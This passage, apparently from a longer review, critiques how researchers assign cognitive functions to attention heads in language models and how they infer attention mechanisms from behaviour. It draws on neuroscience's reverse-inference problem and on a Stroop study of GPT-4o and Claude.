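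Ma and colleagues also tried to improve the models by steering. For each head, they computed the average difference between its output on correctly and incorrectly answered subquestions of one function, then pushed the head's output in that direction. This time they measured whether the answers were correct, on 49 questions whose answers appear in a given paragraph and 100 school maths problems:

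| Model | Paragraph questions: original, masked, steered | Maths problems: original, masked, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57%, 0%, 63% | 82%, 38%, 84% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 37%, 0%, 45% | 64%, 34%, 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57%, 14%, 61% | 94%, 34%, 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51%, 12%, 69% | 91%, 37%, 92% |

Steering the retrieval heads gained between two and nine correct answers out of 49. That is encouraging, though with so few questions only the gain in Qwen3-4B is large. On the maths problems, steering the maths heads gained five correct answers in total across the four models, and so did steering the semantic heads. The steering results therefore don't support the label "mathematical calculation" over "semantic understanding". Masking caused much larger losses, but this experiment has no random-head control, so it is unclear how much of the damage is due to choosing those particular heads.

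### Who chose the labels

GPT-4o chose each label from a list of eight functions defined in its prompt. Three annotators with backgrounds in linguistics or cognitive science then marked each label as right or wrong and settled disagreements together. This check should have removed many careless labels, but it couldn't show whether the list was good, because the annotators used the same list.

Some of the categories in the prompt are hard to tell apart. It defines inference as drawing conclusions from evidence by following logical rules, and logical reasoning as drawing conclusions from premises by following the rules of logic. Ma and colleagues did not test the method with a different list of categories or with shuffled labels. They acknowledge that real reasoning may use several functions at once and that a head may serve more than one.

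In *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), a partly overlapping team, applied a similar method to models that process both images and text. They trained a separate classifier for each head and function, averaged their masking results over five runs and tested the differences for statistical significance. Their subquestions for different functions overlapped in phrasing and length, which makes it less likely that the classifiers relied on question style, though they could still have relied on the kind of answer.

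The new study also used a different list of eight functions, which leaves out syntactic understanding and puts logic-based operations under maths. The researchers again found small sets of heads whose removal did more damage than removing random heads. If researchers can find "functional heads" with two different lists, finding them is weak evidence that either list matches how work is divided within the models.

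### The reverse-inference problem

Brain researchers have made a similar mistake when they scan people doing a new task, see activity in a region that was active in earlier studies of, say, reward, and conclude that the task involves reward too. *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (Poldrack, 2006) calls this reverse inference. It is not logically valid, because the region may be active for other reasons, but it can still provide some evidence. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how selective the region is for reward.

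The same calculation works for attention heads. Suppose we count a head as active when its weight on some earlier item exceeds a set threshold. By Bayes' theorem,

P(retrieval | active) = P(active | retrieval) × P(retrieval) / P(active)

Take 100 invented trials, 50 of which require retrieval. The head is active on 45 of those 50, which looks impressive. But if it is also active on 30 of the other 50, then only 45 of its 75 active trials involve retrieval, or 60%. Seeing the head active has raised the probability of retrieval from 50% to just 60%. Here is the same head under other invented conditions:

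| Head active on trials without retrieval | P(retrieval given active), if 50% of trials need retrieval | P(retrieval given active), if 10% do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 14% |
| 10% | 90% | 50% |

The head is active on 90% of retrieval trials in all four cases, so a researcher who records only retrieval tasks can't tell which case applies.

Poldrack worked through an example using a database of brain-imaging studies. Part of Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe known for its role in language, was active in 166 of 869 comparisons involving language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 others (8%). If the prior probability that language is involved is 50%, activity there raises it to only 69%. Smaller regions were more selective, but an attention head's small size does not guarantee that it is selective. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a head in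 a four-layer transformer that does several different things depending on the context. Researchers who remove such a head can learn that it is important, but not what it is for.

One of the best-known reverse inferences in brain research concerns cognitive conflict, which the Stroop task produces. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of such conflict, until later work found that effort without conflict also activates it. The paper also argues, reasonably, that rejecting every reverse inference would be an overreaction.

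Ma and colleagues' method is better than the simplest reverse inference because their classifier has to distinguish eight functions from each other, so a head that behaves identically on all of them doesn't help. But the classifier can't detect whether a head also serves a function outside those eight, and a head that serves both retrieval and maths in slightly different ways could still rank highly for one of them.

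Another of their experiments may show this problem. Llama 3.1 8B kept none of its original answers to later subquestions on maths, inference, logic and decisions when its retrieval heads were masked, but kept 57% to 93% of them when its semantic heads were masked. Ma and colleagues conclude that higher functions depend on retrieval, as they do in people. However, the retrieval heads stayed masked during the later subquestions, so the model may need these heads for every kind of subquestion. Giving the model the correct retrieved facts while keeping the heads masked would help decide between the two explanations. If the later answers recovered, Ma and colleagues' explanation would be the better one.

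### Heads that work on several tasks

In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) studied whether the same heads serve different tasks. They compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium that have little in common on the surface. In the first, a name task like the one Zhang and Nanda used, the model has to work out that John gave the book to Mary. In the second, it reads a list such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter" and has to give the colour of the pencil.

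A version of activation patching showed which heads mattered most for each of two tasks. Of the 32 most important heads, 25 were the same. In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has appeared before, and late "mover" heads copy a word from the text into the answer. A researcher who had studied only the first task could have wrongly called the mover heads "name heads". The label "copies the word it attends to" is less psychological, but it covers both tasks.

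The tasks differ in how the model directs its mover heads' attention. In the name task, three inhibition heads steer that attention away from the repeated name. In the colour task, the same inhibition heads are active but spread their signal over all the colours. Replacing their outputs with outputs from a different question improved the model's preference for the right colour by 1% to 3%. This is strong evidence against reverse inference, since the heads are active during a task they don't help with.

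Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads in the middle layers to act as they do in the name task, and accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. They had used a description of the heads from one task to work out how to fix another. But tasks don't always share heads. In another task, GPT-2 Small reads the year a war began and has to complete the year it ended with a later one. The heads it uses for this have almost nothing in common with those for the name task.

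Other studies also suggest that functional labels often describe a head's role too narrowly or overstate it. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which masking 50 "retrieval heads" cut performance on step-by-step reasoning by up to half. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines heads that help a model identify the intended sense of an ambiguous word, and suggests that in a model with 14 million parameters these heads may be doing something simpler that the task requires. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports "general-purpose" heads that can help with several relations between words.

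### Do two social abilities share components?

If components can serve several tasks, two abilities that go together in people might also share components in a model. In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is true of theory of mind, which is reasoning about what others believe or want, and pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Brain studies suggest that people use some of the same regions for both.

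Across 48 models, accuracy on theory-of-mind tasks correlated at .68 with accuracy on pragmatic tasks. Theory-of-mind accuracy also predicted pragmatic accuracy better than scores on two general language tests did. These results are consistent with shared components, but also with two separate mechanisms that both improve as models get better.

To look inside 20 of the models, the researchers borrowed a method from brain imaging called functional localisation. They compared the model's activity on stories that require theory of mind with its activity on similar stories that don't. In one pair, the story is the same and only the question changes. A computer glitch turns Nora's fair offer to Ben into an offer of one euro, which he rejects. The model has to say either what Ben believes about Nora or how much money Ben ends up with. The researchers selected the units that responded most differently,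 up to 1% of the total, and set them to zero. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of units that responded alike to both kinds of story. (These units are single entries in the output of each layer, not attention heads, so the study can't assign functions to heads.)

The researchers made six predictions in advance and tested them by averaging over all the models and eight ways of selecting units. The estimates below are on the scale of their statistical model, not in percentage points.

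| Prediction about removing the theory-of-mind units | Estimated difference (95% interval) | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| It lowers theory-of-mind accuracy | .25 (.14 to .35) | Yes |
| It does so more than removing control units | .06 (.02 to .11) | Yes |
| It lowers pragmatic accuracy | .30 (.20 to .39) | Yes |
| It does so more than removing control units | .07 (.02 to .12) | Yes |
| It doesn't lower accuracy on general language tests | .13 (−.10 to .35) | No clear drop |
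| It hurts pragmatics more than general language | .17 (−.07 to .41) | No |

The values in the second and fourth rows matter most, and they are small. Removing that many units of any kind apparently caused most of the damage. Only three of the eight selections did reliably or nearly reliably better than their controls. The selection based on stories about what a speaker intends was not among them, though one would expect it to matter most for pragmatics. The language result is also too uncertain to rule out a drop as large as the one in theory of mind.

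Removing the units also had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and what state they are in. This suggests a more general label for the units, such as "tracking". To predict where Tom will look for keys that someone moved while he was out, a model has to keep track of both the keys and Tom's beliefs. The two social abilities may share components because both need this kind of tracking. Tsvilodub and colleagues consider this possibility and call their evidence for shared social mechanisms "suggestive", which seems right.

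### Fitting a theory of human memory to a head

Labels such as "retrieval" only vaguely specify what a head should do. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Ji-An, Benna and colleagues, 2024) instead measured how well a mathematical model of human recall described each head's attention.

Induction heads are attention heads that continue patterns in the text. If a text contains "light cat table water" and later "light cat", an induction head at the second "cat" attends to the word after the first "cat" and makes "table" more likely as the next word. People do something similar when they recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, they tend to recall its neighbours next, and more often the word that followed it than the word that came before.

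The contextual maintenance and retrieval model (CMR) explains this with a mental context that drifts as each word arrives:

new context = ρ × old context + β × context from the current word

β controls how fast the context drifts, and ρ keeps the context's size constant. Neighbouring words share much of their context, so recalling one brings back the others. In one version of the model, a β of 1 gives recall in exact order, while a β of 0.7 gives a more human-like pattern with some skipping.

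Ji-An and colleagues gave 12 language models a random list of tokens followed by the same list again. They then adjusted CMR's four parameters to fit each head's average attention at different distances from the earlier copy of the current token. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve with four parameters. For the 20 strongest induction heads, CMR's average error was 0.11, compared with 1.0 for the bell curve. The fitted values of β were also in the range found in people.

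The comparison with a bell curve tests the theory against an alternative, which most work on functional labels doesn't do, but a bell curve is a rather weak alternative. An induction head's attention peaks sharply at the word after the match, so a simple rule that puts most attention there and a little on the words either side might fit nearly as well, without any theory of human memory.

The researchers also removed the 10% of heads that CMR fitted best and measured in-context learning on ordinary web text, defined as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In most models, this reduced in-context learning more than removing random heads did. The heads had been selected using random tokens, so their importance carried over to new material. But the researchers point out that the heads may matter for some reason other than their resemblance to human memory.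 Comparing CMR-like heads with an equal number of ordinary induction heads would have tested more directly whether that resemblance matters.

### What would justify a label

Three kinds of evidence would support calling an attention head a retrieval head. Removing the head should damage retrieval more than it damages other functions of similar difficulty. The label should also hold on retrieval tasks that were not used to choose the head. Finally, the label should predict the head's behaviour, or the damage from removing it, better than other plausible labels do.

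| Study | Selective damage | Transfer to new tasks | Better than a rival label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Clear in one model and mixed in another, for one pair of functions | Partial, with no random-head control | Not tested |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | Weak: entity tracking suffered too | Yes on average, but for few of the selections | Theory of mind beat general language in predicting pragmatic scores, but entity tracking remains a rival |
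| Ji-An and colleagues | Not tested across functions | Yes, from random tokens to ordinary text in most models | CMR beat a bell curve in fitting attention, but removal had no rival beyond random heads |
| Merullo and colleagues | Not the aim of the study | Yes, between two unlike tasks | "Copying" covers both tasks, while "finding names" covers one |

Ma and colleagues' maths result is weaker evidence of transfer than it might seem, because the 100 problems come from GSM8K, one of the five benchmarks behind CogQA. Jiang and colleagues do have evidence of selective damage, since masking a function's own heads impaired that function more than masking another function's heads. However, they didn't test rival labels either.

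The missing test would not be hard to run on CogQA. A researcher could sort the same subquestions by the form of the answer, such as a number, a phrase copied from the text, or one of the given options. The researcher would then find heads for each category in the same way, mask them, and see whether the answer-form labels or the cognitive labels better predict which subquestions the model gets wrong. If answer form did as well as cognitive function, there would be little reason to prefer the cognitive labels. Shuffling the cognitive labels, much as Hou and colleagues used random groupings of their tests, would be too weak a comparison on its own because random labels leave the classifier nothing consistent to learn.

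## Judging claims about attention made from behaviour alone

Outsiders can't inspect or change the attention heads of most leading commercial models, but some researchers draw conclusions about these models' attention from their answers alone.

The best-known recent case is the Stroop study by Patel and colleagues, published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026. They concluded that transformer attention is fundamentally limited in its ability to resolve conflict, and that people have a form of control that transformers lack.

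### Stroop lists of up to forty words

The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024. Each model received an image containing one to forty words and had to read the words or name their ink colours. Dolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, lists five kinds of image: colour words in matching ink, colour words in conflicting ink, a mixture of the two, neutral office words, and strings of the letter X. According to heise's *Stroop effect*, the X strings were as long as the colour words.

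Both models read the words almost perfectly. They named the colours of conflicting words well in short lists but poorly in long ones. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91% with five words to 57% with ten, 22% with twenty and 15% with forty. Claude's accuracy was 76% with twenty words and 24% with forty. The journal's press release, EurekAlert!'s *AI fails classic attention test*, reports that accuracy on the conflicting words fell to nearly zero in mixed lists.

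Dolan gives lower figures for what he describes as incongruent trials: 1% for GPT-4o at both twenty and forty words, and 10% for Claude at forty. These figures probably come from the conflicting words in the mixed lists, since they would otherwise contradict the press release.

The argument from these scores to attention goes roughly as follows. Reading is the strongest response for both people and models because they have practised it far more than naming colours. The models named the colours of X strings almost perfectly, so they can see colours and work through a list. They fail when a word competes with the colour, and more so as the list grows. People stay at around 95% even in tests that last up to an hour, which Patel and colleagues attribute to executive control. Transformers have no explicit component for executive control, so its absence must cause the collapse.

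The X strings are a good control because they rule out the simplest alternative explanations, such as poor colour vision or a general inability to give forty answers in order. The results with matching words are less useful because a model can answer correctly by reading the words.

The near-zero scores in mixed lists mean that the models were reading the words rather than guessing. A model that guessed among five colours would get about 20% right, while one that read the words would get every conflicting item wrong. It is less clear whether the models were reading or guessing in the lists where every word conflicted. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Supplementary Materials*, described performance on incongruent trials as falling towards chance, whereas the abstract of the published paper describes a near-total collapse.

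The behavioural claim that words interfere with colour naming in these models when lists are long is well supported. The rest of the argument is about why this interference occurs.

### What the accuracy curve leaves out

Percentages make GPT-4o's decline look like a growing inability to name colours. Multiplying each percentage by the length of the list gives a different impression:

| Words in list | GPT-4o's accuracy | Correct answers per list | Accuracy if it switches to reading at a steady rate | Accuracy if it switches after five words |
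|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91% | 4.6 | 91% | 91% |
| 10 | 57% | 5.7 | 84% | 46% |
| 20 | 22% | 4.4 | 73% | 23% |
| 40 | 15% | 6.0 | 56% | 11% |

GPT-4o got about five words right however long the list was. The last two columns show the predictions of two simple models of the decline. In the first, GPT-4o has about a 3% chance at each word of switching to reading for the rest of the list. This fits the five-word result but predicts far too little decline on longer lists. In the second, GPT-4o does as well on the first five words as it does on a five-word list, then reads the rest. These predictions are much closer to the actual results.

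This calculation doesn't show that GPT-4o switches after five words. The correct answers could be scattered through the list, or the model could name every colour in some lists and read all the words in others. Claude's scores don't fit a fixed switching point either, because they work out at about 15 correct answers in a twenty-word list and fewer than 10 in a forty-word list. Switching partway through, scattered errors and failures on whole lists would need quite different explanations. A plot of accuracy at each position in the list would separate them without access to the inside of the model.

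### Rival explanations for the collapse

A model has to turn an image into vectors before it can answer a question about it, and those vectors may represent a word's meaning strongly and its colour weakly. In 2021, OpenAI researchers reported that their CLIP model, which was trained to match images with text, identified an apple as an iPod when someone had stuck a note reading "iPod" on it. If something similar happens to coloured words, the colour is partly lost before the model begins to answer, and better control over the answer could not fully recover it. The X strings don't test this explanation, because they contain no meaningful word.

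The obvious test is to present the list as text, with each word next to a colour label. In CogBattery's text-based Stroop test, the largest models showed about as much interference as people, but that study used other models and a different procedure. Running the same models on the same lists in both formats would be much more informative.

A model may also make errors by losing its place in the list. If it skips one word early on, all its later answers move up by one and most of them will be wrong. If models skipped words in general, they would also have done worse on X strings, and they did not. They may still skip only when word and colour conflict, which would be easy to detect because the wrong answers would be the ink colours of neighbouring words. Skipping can't explain the results on mixed lists, where the models must have been reading the words. But heise reports that accuracy fell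 at forty words even when word and colour matched, so length seems to cause some errors without any conflict.

**Copying earlier answers.** A model's answers become part of its input. In n-back, Hu and Lewis found that a model's early mistakes made it more likely to keep following the wrong rule. Similarly, a model that repeats the printed word in its first one or two answers here could continue that pattern. Mixed lists would make this worse, because reading gives the right answer on every matching word. A researcher could test this by supplying correct answers for the first twenty words of a forty-word list and checking whether the model answers the rest correctly.

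**Training on reading.** Models learn to transcribe documents, and an image of forty words looks more like a document than an image of five does. A habit of transcription alone would also make models copy out the neutral office words, but TechRadar reports that they did better on those than on conflicting words. The habit may override the task only when the printed word is a possible answer.

Misunderstanding the task seems less likely. In one conversation in January 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received an image of ten colour words, each shown in a conflicting colour, without any instructions. It recognised the Stroop test and listed the words with their colours, but got only seven of the ten right. Patel and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can recognise the task without having the control needed to do it. That interpretation is reasonable, but it rests on a single list, and a model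 can name a test without having determined what the user wants.

Several of these explanations could be true together, and some are compatible with a version of Patel's. For example, a model that copies its earlier mistakes is, in a sense, failing to keep to its goal. But the explanations point to different fixes. Better image encoding would help in one case, and training on long lists or asking for one word at a time would help in others. None of these fixes requires a new attention mechanism.

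### From missing control to missing architecture

Ruling out these rival explanations is not enough to establish the claim about architecture. Patel told Dolan that transformer attention can put only a "soft constraint" on reading, whereas executive control would impose a hard one. The softmax is soft in that it never gives any position a weight of exactly zero, but the constraint can still be strong. If a distracting item scores 10 points below the relevant one, it gets about 1/22,000 as much weight. Later layers can also cancel what an earlier head has added.

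A trained model may have a function even if nobody built in a component for it. For example, training produces attention heads that detect repeated words, though nobody designs them to. The inhibition heads that Merullo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Medium steer attention away from a distracting name, which is a small, specialised example of suppression. *Understanding large language models demands distinguishing human projection from machine cognition* argues more generally that a description of the transformer architecture explains little about how a trained model works.

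Patel's caveat weakens the architectural claim further. He expects that models with more training data could handle longer lists reliably, in which case the architecture doesn't prevent them from doing the task. He argues that such a model would have learned gating specific to this task, whereas human control works without heavy training on each new task. He may be right, but this is a claim about generalisation across tasks, which a single task can't test. A better test would be to train a model on long Stroop lists and then give it other kinds of conflict that it had not practised.

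The study also has no comparison that isolates attention. To blame the transformer's attention mechanism, one would want a model that had similar training but a different architecture and did not collapse. If a recurrent network trained on the same images and text failed in the same way, self-attention would be a poor explanation.

Even in people, the link between Stroop interference and executive control is open to dispute. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* describes an experiment that timed people's brain responses to words and coloured objects as they passively viewed them. The difference between the two timings correlated with how much Stroop interference a person showed, although passive viewing should need little executive control. So some of the variation between people may come from how quickly they process words and colours.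 Executive control may still play a part in the Stroop task, but the size of the interference effect doesn't directly measure how much control someone has.

*Moving From Bilingual Traits to States*, a paper on research into bilingual people, calls for a linking hypothesis whenever researchers claim that a task requires "attention control" or "inhibition". For the Stroop study, researchers would need to say which part of the model represents the ink colour, which represents the word, and where one should suppress the other.

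### No attention weights, and models from 2024 and 2025

Patel and colleagues could not have measured attention in GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't give outside researchers these models' attention weights. The published paper's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, describes only accuracy. When Patel says that conflict resolution degrades "at the signal level", he is therefore interpreting the scores and offering a hypothesis about signals that nobody has yet recorded.

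The age of the models is a lesser problem, but it limits how far the result extends. According to TechRadar, the researchers also ran smaller tests in September 2025 on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found only slight improvements. These models came out in 2025, so the result was not limited to the 2024 generation. But the study doesn't cover any model released in 2026, and a claim about what transformers fundamentally cannot do should hold for later transformers too.

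GPT-5 can also solve the task perfectly by writing and running a program. Patel regards this as avoiding the test, much as a person could avoid it by blurring their vision until the words were unreadable. He is right if the question is whether the model can suppress reading, but a program is a good method if the question is only whether GPT-5 can report the colours. The two questions need separate scores, and a tester who can't see whether a closed model used a tool may mix them.

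### Anderson's argument about mental images

Psychologists faced this general problem long before language models existed. In the 1970s, they disagreed about whether people imagine objects using something like pictures or something like written descriptions. An experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler seemed to favour pictures. People saw drawings of two objects and judged whether the objects had the same shape. The time they took increased linearly with the angle between the objects, as if they were turning a mental picture at a constant speed.

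John Anderson argued in a 1978 paper, "Arguments concerning representations for mental imagery", that such results can't settle the question. A representation predicts nothing until a theory also specifies the processes that operate on it. Someone who changes the representation can therefore change the processes to compensate. Suppose a picture theory explains the data. A description theory can copy it like this:

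1. Translate the description into the corresponding picture.
2. Apply whatever process the picture theory uses.
3. Translate the result back into a description.

The copy gives the same answers as the original. In a more natural description theory of the rotation experiment, the object's orientation would be stored as a number and changed one degree at a time, so larger angles would also take longer.

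Anderson's argument requires the translation to preserve every distinction that matters in the original. The copy's steps must also take suitable amounts of time if it is to match people's response times as well as their answers. Critics including Zenon Pylyshyn, an opponent of the picture theory, objected that two theories that predict the same data needn't explain them equally well. A theory that can match any result by adjusting its processes doesn't explain why one result occurred rather than another. Anderson accepted that other considerations, such as simplicity and especially evidence from physiology, could help to decide between theories.

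A very simple version of Anderson's move works in an attention head. Doubling every number in the head's queries and halving every number in its keys leaves all the scores the same, because a product such as 2 × 3 becomes 4 × 1.5. The queries and keys have changed, but the attention weights and the model's answers have not, so no behavioural test could distinguish the two versions.

That example poses no problem for anyone studying attention weights, because the weights are the same in both versions. But models that give the same answers can also have different attention weights.

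### Different attention, same answers

Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* using bounded Dyck languages, which are sequences of correctly nested brackets with a limit on nesting depth. The model has to predict what can come next. For instance, after ( [ ] {, the only closing bracket allowed is }.

The intuitive solution is to attend to the most recent bracket that is still open. But a model can also succeed by attending to everything equally. Suppose an earlier layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth, and that a closing bracket contributes the exact opposite of the bracket it closes:

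| Bracket | What it contributes | Weight in a focused head | Weight in an even head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ( | + round, depth 1 | 0 | .25 |
| [ | + square, depth 2 | 0 | .25 |
| ] | − square, depth 2 | 0 | .25 |
| { | + curly, depth 2 | 1 | .25 |

The focused head passes on "curly". In the even head, the two square brackets cancel, leaving a quarter each of "round, depth 1" and "curly, depth 2". If the network's next step picks the deepest remaining bracket, it also gets "curly". Both models predict }, although the attention entropy is 0 bits in the first head and 2 bits, the maximum for four positions, in the second. Someone who assumed that good performance requires focused attention would therefore be wrong about the second model.

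This example illustrates, in simplified form, a condition that Wen and colleagues derived. Roughly, a pair of brackets that has already closed must have no net effect on the prediction. Many attention patterns meet this condition, including some that look nearly random. Wen and colleagues also trained small transformers in the usual way and found that successful models often had very different attention patterns, many of which did not resemble the intuitive solution.

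The result comes from small models and an artificial language, and its exact condition applies to two-layer transformers whose first layer has already found each bracket's type and depth. It concerns the attention pattern of a single layer, so examining the whole network might still reveal how a model works. Attention patterns in large language models may be less free to vary, because those models have to do many tasks with the same heads. Still, the result shows that one can't safely infer an attention pattern from a good score.

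### More than one explanation of the same network

One might hope that full access to a model would always settle the matter. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to calculate it:

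- "A or B" is true, and "A and B" is false.
- "A but not B" is true, or "B but not A" is true.

Both algorithms give the same answer for every input, so the question is which one a network uses. Méloux and colleagues tried two common strategies for finding out. The first is to find a part of the network that reproduces its behaviour and then work out what that part computes. The second is to start with a possible algorithm, look for activations that play the role of its intermediate steps, and check them with interventions. Each strategy produced more than one acceptable explanation. Several parts of the same network could reproduce its behaviour, a single part could have several interpretations, and different algorithms could pass the same causal checks.

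These were small feed-forward networks without attention, and stricter criteria for what counts as an explanation would leave fewer candidates. A large network has many intermediate steps, which give researchers more places to tell two algorithms apart but also allow more candidate explanations. It is therefore unclear how common the problem is in language models.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be useful even if it isn't unique, as long as it predicts what the network will do and shows how to change it. The n-back interventions can be judged by that standard. Removing the distractors' letter content reliably raised d', whether or not interference is the only correct description of the errors.

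### Does different behaviour mean a different mechanism?

Researchers who compare people and models often infer different mechanisms from different behaviour, but draw no conclusion about mechanisms when the behaviour is the same. This rule resembles Teller's logic of linking propositions, but both parts of it need qualifying.

Different behaviour implies different internal workings only if the two systems are doing the same task with equivalent input. Prompt and format can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing any of its parameters. Grok 4 Fast, for example, scored very differently on the text and picture versions of Spatial Working Memory, although the same model took both. People and models also receive the Stroop test differently. A person looks at the words in the list one after another, while a model receives the whole image at once. Some of the gap between them may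 come from that difference alone.

The first half also depends on what counts as a different mechanism. Two attention heads could both find a target by comparing letters, one with a gap of 1 point between the target and its neighbour and the other with a gap of 5. They would make errors at very different rates, but most people would say they use the same method with different precision. If every numerical difference counts as a different mechanism, the rule is true but trivial. If "mechanism" means something broader, such as having or lacking executive control, a difference in scores isn't enough to show a different mechanism.

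**Similar behaviour.** The second half is right that a match never proves a shared mechanism. But a match can be evidence for one, and how strong it is depends on how surprising the match would be otherwise. Suppose a researcher initially gives a 50% probability to the idea that people and a model share a mechanism:

| What matches | Chance of a match with a shared mechanism | Chance of a match with different mechanisms | Probability of a shared mechanism afterwards |
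|---|---|---|---|
| Both are above 90% correct | .9 | .8 | 53% |
| Both make the same unusual errors in the same conditions | .8 | .1 | 89% |

The figures are invented. For language models, the .1 in the second row is often too low, because models may have learned human errors from their training text. Von der Malsburg and Padó made this point about grammatical mistakes.

Good performance can also rule mechanisms out. Gong proved that a one-layer transformer without a feed-forward network can't detect n-back matches if its attention weights are fixed. A good score from a model with this architecture is therefore enough to show that its attention depends on the letters. The Stroop argument would be just as strong if someone proved that no transformer could name the colours in a long list, but Patel doesn't claim that.

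### What each kind of evidence permits

Behavioural scores are enough to support claims about behaviour, which often matter most. Someone who wants to use GPT-4o to read off the colours in a long list should know that it fails, whatever the cause.

Researchers can test a hypothesis about attention against a model's attention weights as well as its behaviour. Gong and Zhang found a correlation between attention to the target and n-back accuracy. This correlation made the precision account worth testing but could not confirm it.

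Several kinds of intervention support causal claims. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) treats four findings about an attention head as separate evidence: whether disabling the head harms the answer, whether a classifier can read the relevant information from it, whether restoring its activation repairs the answer on the same prompt, and whether that activation has the same effect in a different prompt. A head can pass the first three tests and fail the last, so a claim about its general role needs the last one too. Quirke also cautions that a failed transfer doesn't rule out a portable signal in some untested component.

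| Evidence | What a researcher may claim | What remains unsupported | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores only | How well the model does in each condition, which errors it makes, and that it doesn't use a mechanism that provably can't produce those scores | That a particular internal part, or its absence, causes the errors | Words interfere with colour naming in long lists |
| Scores and attention weights from the same trials | Which heads' attention goes with the behaviour, and whether a prediction stated in advance came true | That the attention causes the behaviour | Attention to the target rises with n-back accuracy |
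| Scores and interventions, with suitable controls | That changing this part changes the behaviour in the models and prompts tested | That this is the only correct explanation, or that it holds for other models and prompts | Removing distractors' letter content raises d' |

People who use closed models usually have only the evidence in the first row. Some companies also return the probabilities of a few likely answers, which makes the behavioural evidence more precise but shows nothing about attention. An outside researcher's best option is often to find an open model that makes the same errors under the same conditions and test the explanation there. Applying the result to the closed model still requires assuming that similar behaviour comes from a similar mechanism, which is more reasonable if the two models also respond alike to new variations of the test, such as lists with the first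 twenty answers filled in.
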